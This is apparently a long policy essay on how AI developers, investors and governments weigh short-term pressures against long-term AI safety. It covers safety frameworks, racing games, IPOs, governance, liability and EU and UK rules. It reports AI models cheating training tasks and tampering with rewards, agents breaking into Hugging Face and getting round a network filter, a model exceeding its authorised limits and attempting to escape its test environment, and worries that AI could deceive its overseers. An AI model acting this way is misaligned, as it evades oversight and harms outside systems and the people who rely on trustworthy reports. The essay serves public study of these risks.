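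Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal the company set in February 2026, which was to build its own method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

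Outsiders can check a dated goal like this more easily than a general promise to be careful, but this one covered less than eleven months. Anthropic wants its goals to be "ambitious, yet achievable". That standard suits a well-defined engineering task but tends to exclude problems that nobody knows how to solve.

The policy does prepare for one large change, the automation of AI research. Anthropic will treat that threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI research done by AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic's illustration of doubling starts from a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic can act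 when it expects such a doubling, without waiting until the year is over to measure it.

In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). So the rewritten policy still has some effect on how the company operates.

GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. In its view, whether the rewrite helps depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Some supporters also argue that the old pledge made sense mainly as a model for regulation, and that a company acting alone could never have kept the overall risk low.

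Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In an earlier post, he acknowledges that the company had technically reserved the right to change the policy, but he regards the change as the end of its experiment in restricting itself. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among reasons to doubt the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by citing sacrifices the company had made as reasons to trust it, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's AI safety law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were large sacrifices.

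By Anthropic's own account, the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. A cynic would say that it withdrew the promise just before keeping it would have required a sacrifice. Anthropic would say that a company should disclose early that it may not keep a promise. Its explanation is consistent with a concern about competition, since it also wants outside bodies to judge the safety of all frontier developers and countries to harmonise their rules. A company that merely wanted to avoid the sacrifice would have less reason to ask for that, although asking commits it to little. Either way, outsiders have lost the clearest test of the company's willingness to stop. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it always has been.

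### How outsiders grade the plans

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower and safer AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received C+ (2.67 on a scale where an A is 4), OpenAI C+ (2.31) and Google DeepMind C (2.08). The other five received a D or D−. No company did better than a D in existential safety, which includes planning for AI that people might not be able to control.

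The index reflects the judgements of people selected by a campaign group, so small differences between companies mean little. The edition also predates Anthropic's rewrite. The low marks for existential safety are more convincing than the rankings because they match what the companies' own researchers say about the state of the problem.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a stated capability threshold at which the company would stop development. The scores apply only to the written frameworks, and a company could behave better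 or worse than its framework suggests.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks at conduct instead. It uses public disclosures to score sixteen companies on eight commitments they made to the US government, starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. But weight security also takes years to build and brings in no customers, so some companies may be neglecting it, and public disclosures can't distinguish neglect from secrecy.

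Anthropic's review of its first year found much smaller lapses. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Lapses this small suggest that it took the detailed procedures seriously, but they are little evidence of whether it would have honoured the expensive part of the policy.

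### Dates for capability, conditions for safety

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. It states its safety promise as a condition. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company says that fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

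Tying a safety plan to a condition can be better than tying it to a date. If OpenAI announced that it would solve alignment by March 2028, it would be under pressure to declare success that month. A condition lets it take as long as it needs, provided it really will wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) offers some evidence that it might. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which it had discussed that September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

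But people plan their work around dates. Managers can hire staff and buy computers to meet a target in March 2028, and they can see in 2027 whether they are behind. They can't tell whether they are behind on a condition that has no date. Unless the company also states how much progress in alignment it needs by the end of 2027, safety researchers may not find out that they needed another three years until the automated researcher is ready.

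In July 2023 OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It created a superalignment team for this, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that month. The deadline would have been July 2027, eight months before OpenAI's present target for an automated researcher. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

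The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it work on alignment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with the team, wrote in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a section of *Situational Awareness*, that existing methods for controlling AI would not work on superhuman systems, but he was optimistic about muddling through. If AI is to do much of the safety research, an automated researcher in March 2028 could count as a safety milestone as well as a capability one, and not every capability target should be seen as a threat.

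Anthropic recognises in its policy that once AI automates research, AI systems may produce much of the analysis that developers use to judge whether AI is safe, and may also be good at deceiving people. It wants very high standards of evidence at that point, including a serious check on whether the systems have manipulated the results. Under this plan, developers would therefore need a reliable way to check the automated researcher before relying on it, and they would have to develop that without its help.

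Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X on 9 September 2026 that the company was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that Anthropic was not clearly on course to solve the problem. Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He said Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%.

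Some reports made Hubinger's post sound broader than it was. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the post accurately but concludes that Hubinger's employer has "no plan for the problem". Hubinger was writing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He considered the risk from existing models low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. RMF24's *Sztuczna inteligencja unicestwi ludzkość?* reports that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself faster than people had expected. The 10% figure was his own estimate.

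In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had already called most current language models pretty well aligned and explained why he was still very worried about later ones. Others who work on alignment say much the same. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

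This helps explain the short horizons in safety frameworks. Anthropic can set a date for finding jailbreaks because its researchers have a method in mind. They have no such method for aligning superintelligence, so the company cannot honestly set a date for that, and a roadmap to 2035 would not supply the method. The company could, however, say how much progress it expects before each step in capability, and what it will do if that progress doesn't come. The old pledge was a crude answer to the second question.

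In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critic writing as CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company now intends to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors to do alignment research before going further. Anthropic has not published such a plan. Even if the inference is wrong, CA23's objection would apply to any developer that hoped to do the hardest safety work at the last moment, because it could pause only for as long as it was ahead. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, whereas OpenAI's superalignment team had allowed four years for its work.

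## What pushes AI developers toward the short term, and what holds them back?

Before blaming a developer's haste on short-horizon bias, we have to ask what a patient company would do in its place.

### Why a patient company might still race

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each delay a powerful model for a year of safety work or race to release it. The scores below count everything a company cares about, including the welfare of people not yet born, which counts as much as the welfare of people alive today. Each cell gives A's score, then B's.

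| | B delays | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 8, 8 | 2, 9 |
| A races | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B delays, company A scores 9 by racing and 8 by delaying. If B races, A scores 4 by racing and 2 by delaying. A does better by racing in either case, and B faces the same choice, so both race and score 4. Both would gain from a rule that forced them to delay, because each would then score 8. A might score defeat at only 2 because it thinks B is careless, or because it fears what B would do with the power. Neither worry is short-sighted, so haste alone does not prove short-horizon bias.

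Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a richer version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which each team chooses how careful to be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out their model. A team has a capability c, picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and gets a score of c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and a disaster leaves every team with zero. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each one chooses

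s = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is the highest capability a team could have, n is the number of teams, and e is their enmity, which runs from 0 (a team is just as happy if a rival wins safely) to 1 (a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster). With μ at 1 and two complete enemies, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger altogether. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are.

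In the simple game, racing hurts only the loser. Now suppose that racing has a 20% chance of destroying both companies if one races and a 36% chance if both race, and that a destroyed company scores zero.

| | B delays | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 8, 8 | 1.6, 7.2 |
| A races | 7.2, 1.6 | 2.6, 2.6 |

Company A should now delay if it expects company B to delay, and race if it expects B to race. Neither company gains by breaking a truce that the other keeps, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. This holds whenever the danger from one company racing alone exceeds one in nine. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue along similar lines that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

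Concern for later generations affects a company's choice mainly through how it scores destruction. If A scores it at −100 instead of zero, A should delay even when B races, because joining would raise the chance of destruction from 20% to 36% and lower A's expected score from about −18 to −33. But if B would build the same dangerous system anyway and A's entry adds no risk, A faces the same chance of losing 100 either way, and racing is again the better choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals can even claim that its entry lowers the risk. The choice therefore depends largely on whether one more racer adds risk, which each developer judges for itself.

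Companies may also face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each agrees to delay as long as the other does, and to race forever after a breach. Cheating in the original game gains a company one point now but loses it four in every later round, so each company does at least as well by keeping the agreement if the chance of another round is always at least 20%. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and neither can win outright in a single round.

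### Are shareholders in a hurry?

Investors could make a company more short-sighted than its managers want to be. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed American companies. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and more than half said they would delay a new project, even at a small cost in value. AI safety research is the same kind of spending, since a company can cut it for a quarter without customers noticing.

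John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) studied what companies did, rather than what these executives said they would do. They matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. However, Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) found in US tax returns that listed companies spent more on research than comparable private ones.

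The Harvard law professor Mark Roe thinks the problem of stock-market short-termism is overstated. In *Missing the Target* (2022), he argues that if stock markets were depriving the American economy of long-term investment, corporate research should have shrunk, but it has grown. Capital spending did weaken, but so did capital spending in countries where firms depend less on stock markets. Investors have also valued companies such as Amazon very highly even though they earned little for years. Roe adds that people often call a company short-sighted when it is merely selfish. A factory owner who thinks a century ahead might still pollute a river if other people drink from it.

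AI investors fit Roe's account well, because they aren't buying for next quarter's earnings. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so buyers paid about 22 times a year's revenue at that rate for a company that had just made an operating loss of $567 million. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

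But an investor who is patient about profits may still be indifferent to harm. Someone who expects to collect dividends in 2040 has no financial reason to care about a catastrophe in 2060, or about damage that falls on strangers in 2030. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, while their gains have no limit, so they may favour gambles that a careful person bearing all the losses would refuse. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who treats rogue AI agents as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and slower deployment, all of which would cost shareholders money.

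Computing commitments also make delay expensive. Anthropic must pay about $70 billion of its commitments within 12 months, whether or not it has a new model on sale. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, so it could afford a pause of several months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to afford.

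Anthropic's initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement with Nvidia, Alphabet and other technology companies raised another $26 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed their first day, 19 November, at just over $97. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before selling freely, and the co-founders up to 365. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) found that companies increase research and capital spending more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares are about to become saleable. If that pattern applies to Anthropic, short-term pressure would be greatest around May and November 2027.

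OpenAI has delayed its initial public offering, and the latest reported date is the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). In June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, was holding out for a higher valuation. By September he was telling Fortune that the company would not rush, which Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported alongside growing worries about safety. OpenAI has meanwhile cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected. The delay lets OpenAI go a little longer without quarterly reports, but the company still has to impress investors to raise money, and its commercial reasons for waiting make the delay poor evidence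 of caution.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares, Anthropic explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It also warns buyers that it may delay or give up opportunities for that purpose even if the share price suffers, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

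Public benefit corporation status does more to protect directors who choose safety than to make them choose it. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with those of the public, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. Injured members of the public cannot sue on this ground, nor can anyone acting on behalf of people not yet born. Anthropic thought the status was not enough because it makes directors accountable only to stockholders.

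Early in 2026 Anthropic put its government business at risk by refusing to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the dispute with the Pentagon arguably drew attention to the company's public benefit status, and that such episodes could make some investors value the shares less. The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up money on principle. But an ordinary company may also turn down a customer, so Anthropic's public benefit status may have made little difference.

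Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give directors a reason to use their freedom. The trustees hold no equity in the company, and they elect four of its seven directors. They cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but the board majority they elect could. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. They cast those votes as a block, so any four of them can decide the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Public shareholders cannot outvote either group.

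Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, believes the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also judges that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the Trust can protect Anthropic from its investors, but not from its founders and staff. That may be enough while the founders put safety first. The arrangement will change once most of them have left, when directors will serve staggered three-year terms that make a takeover slower, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

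The best-documented test of the Trust came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Trust. The change went through, and no objection from the trustees has become public. They may have agreed that the old pledge was unworkable, or won concessions in private, but there is still no publicly known case of the Trust stopping something that management wanted.

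The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. It held about 26% of the company's shares when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. An earlier version of this arrangement failed under pressure. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

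The board had the legal power to overrule everyone, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff. The Foundation has kept similar powers and would face the same difficulty. When OpenAI explained in September 2026 why it had delayed Astra, it cited its Preparedness Framework and did not mention the Foundation. Managers seem to have made the decision, which reflects well on them, but it means the Foundation's power to overrule them has still not been tested.

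### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026. Much of what they stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Company and start | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Training tasks that models could cheat at | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Environments that passed a new review |
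| OpenAI, July | Agents in a security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Some frontier training, including part of Astra's | Two weeks; a larger run until 28 August | Most training, under stricter controls |
| Anthropic, summer | Models reached real computer systems during security tests | Security tests of unreleased models; riskier training environments | Up to several weeks | The tests and most of the training |
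| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got round a network filter | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards | No date announced in September |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | The release planned for October | Shelved | No date announced in September |

The companies themselves are the sources for OpenAI's earlier pause and Anthropic's two pauses. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

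These pauses cost money. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and by 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. But four of the five pauses were responses to something that had already gone wrong or to a problem that a test had just revealed in a finished model. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim, and another break-in could have led to lawsuits within months. A company that cared only about the next two years might therefore have paused too.

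Anthropic's April freeze is better evidence of foresight, because it came before any of these incidents were public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was creating practice tasks faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and others were impossible to complete honestly. The company stopped all changes for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the task environments and reinstated those only after repairing them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The teams had to meet strict criteria before returning, and most had done so by early summer.

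Anthropic later tested whether such flaws matter by deliberately training a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The freeze therefore probably prevented some dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason for it, because a model that cheats is a worse product.

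Anthropic initially missed the incidents that caused its summer pause. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic found it only after it began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. Anthropic conceded in a later assessment that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Companies can pause only for dangers they notice, and a problem that would emerge over twenty years is much harder to notice than a break-in.

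Developers kept competing during the pauses. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to raise safeguards and prepare for similar systems elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic maintained that month that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. OpenAI does not seem to have suffered much for stopping. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, when OpenAI paused. Other things affected sales, but a developer can clearly lose two weeks without losing the race. No leading developer has yet tested the effect of losing a year.

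### Asking everyone to slow down

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having the industry coordinate its pace, and finally having countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did.

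Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety. President Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails.

In August, Anthropic had already distinguished pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which means a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" that binds everyone. Lawfulness matters because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies probably need government help to coordinate a slowdown safely. Verification matters because, as in the repeated game, a truce is worth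 little if nobody can see a breach. Evaluators inside the companies might provide this verification, although under Armstrong and colleagues' model they should be careful about telling each company how close its rivals are.

A company trapped by competition would ask for a binding rule, but so might a company that doesn't expect to get one. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company confirms that, apart from the evaluators, it will not slow down alone, and claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

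Amodei sounded firmer on the day the shares started trading. He promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it takes to be confident that AI systems are safe, and added that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not say what would count as confidence or who would judge it, so his promise does not replace the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. It does warn shareholders, so they would find it harder to complain if Anthropic stopped.

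### Making developers pay sooner

Liability could change a developer's incentives without an agreement between rivals. Suppose a company would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model six months early, but doing so adds a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a company with only $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected bill is $200 million and it still gains by releasing early.

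Compulsory insurance closes that gap. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion, which the developer would have to pay before the release. The cost of a later harm would then appear in this year's accounts, so even a chief executive focused on the short term would consider it. Financial assurance has a similar effect in mining, where it makes owners face the cost of cleanup before they dig. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge less for good ones.

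The type of liability insurance a developer buys affects how much it pays for long-run risk. Many policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. A developer with such a policy would pay little in premiums for damage that appeared twenty years after a release, because it could stop buying cover before then. The premium for a policy that covered all damage from this year's releases, whenever it was discovered, would properly account for delayed damage, but insurers are reluctant to sell cover they cannot price.

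Some insurers are already reluctant to cover AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Nuclear power was also hard to insure in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The pool gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The law also caps the industry's liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above the cap.

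Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the developers built models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. Courts usually compensate people for harm that has already happened, which makes it difficult to sue over harm that might happen.

Neither liability nor insurance works for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay the claim. A developer therefore loses nothing by being uninsured against it. Its shareholders would lose everything, but for Anthropic that is only $1.5 trillion at the offer price. At the US government's usual value for a life, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $4,000 trillion, over 2,600 times as much. A permanent dictatorship would also escape payment, because it would control the courts.

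The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages when a developer causes a small accident that could have been an uninsurable disaster. Suppose one disaster costing $10 trillion occurs for every 1,000 accidents costing $10 million each. Each accident then carries $10 billion of risk that nobody would otherwise pay for. Weil would charge the developer for that risk after the accident, because courts might no longer exist to collect damages after a disaster. Judges would have to estimate the odds of a disaster from a case in which none happened. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In this example, that limit would be $90 million, less than 1% of the $10 billion Weil would charge.

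## How do governments plan for AI beyond the current term?

Liability and insurance cannot make a developer pay for extinction or a permanent dictatorship, so governments have to prevent those outcomes in other ways. Several now regulate frontier developers, test their models or negotiate with each other about AI. Most of this work concerns models that exist now or will appear within about a year. Some governments have also asked what AI might do decades from now, but they have seldom given much money or power to the people studying the question.

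### What Europe asks about future models

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed binding law on frontier AI. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

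The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include concentration of power. One factor it must consider is whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Lock-in by a small group could therefore count, but a developer might reasonably conclude that none of its models would cause it alone. Gradual disempowerment is even harder to include because it would result from many models together.

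Under the code, signatories look ahead over several periods. In its report on each model, a signatory describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. When it reviews its safety framework, normally once a year, it considers how it expects to build its models and how it expects people to use them over the next twelve months. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached, however far ahead that may be. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the signatory has to justify it and explain its assumptions.

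Such a forecast could let a developer start early on safeguards that take a long time to put in place. The code requires the developer to describe, in general terms, the safeguards it would need at each level, and to act if it can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable. But it sets no date for starting work on the slow safeguards. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework, so its staff could at least notice if the developer's plans don't match its forecast.

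CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, has called the threshold of 10^25 calculations outdated and asked for a higher one (Euronews, 2025). Many more models cross it now than when legislators agreed on it in 2023. However, developers also need fewer calculations to get the same result. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model with about a twenty-seventh of the calculations, and the new model would fall well below the threshold. Raising the threshold would spare some developers paperwork, but it would also leave more of these efficient models to the Commission's discretion.

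### Why Europe postponed its other duties

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses benefit claims or helps judges. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of these rules. It moved the start for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, it delayed the start by a year, to 2 August 2028.

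The EU said it was not ready. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the same delays. The European Commission had first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but may arrive before the standards do.

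Civil society groups answered that the Commission should have produced the guidance and funded the authorities. ECNL, a group that defends civic freedoms, complained in *AI Omnibus* that the Commission had done no proper impact assessment and had never set up the advisory forum that the Act promised. In EDRi's joint paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine organisations warned that companies now know they can use the period before a law applies to attack the parts they dislike.

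They also identified an incentive to release systems before the new deadline. A system already on the market by then can avoid the full duties unless its maker changes it substantially. Suppose a company sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027. Under the Omnibus, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements, while a rival that launches in January 2028 must meet them all. The company also has a reason not to improve its product, since a significant change would end the exemption. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

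The law firm Steptoe points out that the Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The EU therefore kept its rules on loss of control while delaying those on job applications, so the delay does not show that it neglected distant dangers in particular. Most of the people who lose protection are alive now. The delay does have one long-term drawback, because the high-risk rules require human oversight of AI in courts, welfare offices and police forces, where governments might gradually come to depend on it. By 2028, some of these institutions may have AI that would be expensive to remove.

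The AI Act should survive changes of leadership better than most policies described here, because repealing any of it takes a majority of the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states. The AI Office's budget is less secure. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the office enough staff and money, but "without prejudice" to the EU's next long-term budget, which leaves the amount to later negotiations.

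### British tests without a British law

Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a group of government researchers who test frontier models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it in February 2025. In a statement at the time, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister said its staff would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

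In practice, the institute's remit is broader than its new name suggests. In a House of Lords exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister said that it also tests whether models can copy themselves or deceive people, two abilities that matter for loss of control. According to another exchange in June 2026, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute was one of only a few organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. The same minister described £1.6 billion of investment in British AI companies and hardware, about 24 times the roughly £66 million that the institute gives as its annual budget.

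Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. It was not established by an act of parliament, so ministers could close it or change its purpose on their own. Parliament has also had some trouble supervising it. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its request to meet the institute had still not been confirmed after almost two months. In the same week, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (UK Parliament, 2026), a letter from another committee, asked the new minister for AI what the Hugging Face break-in meant for the country's safety framework.

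British officials look further ahead in their risk assessments, but only slightly in the best-known one, the National Risk Register, which describes emergencies that could strike the country. They estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over the next five years, and of a deliberate attack over the next two. These periods suit emergency planners, who need to know how many generators or hospital beds to have ready. But the register would not include an AI disaster that officials expected in 2035 until about 2030.

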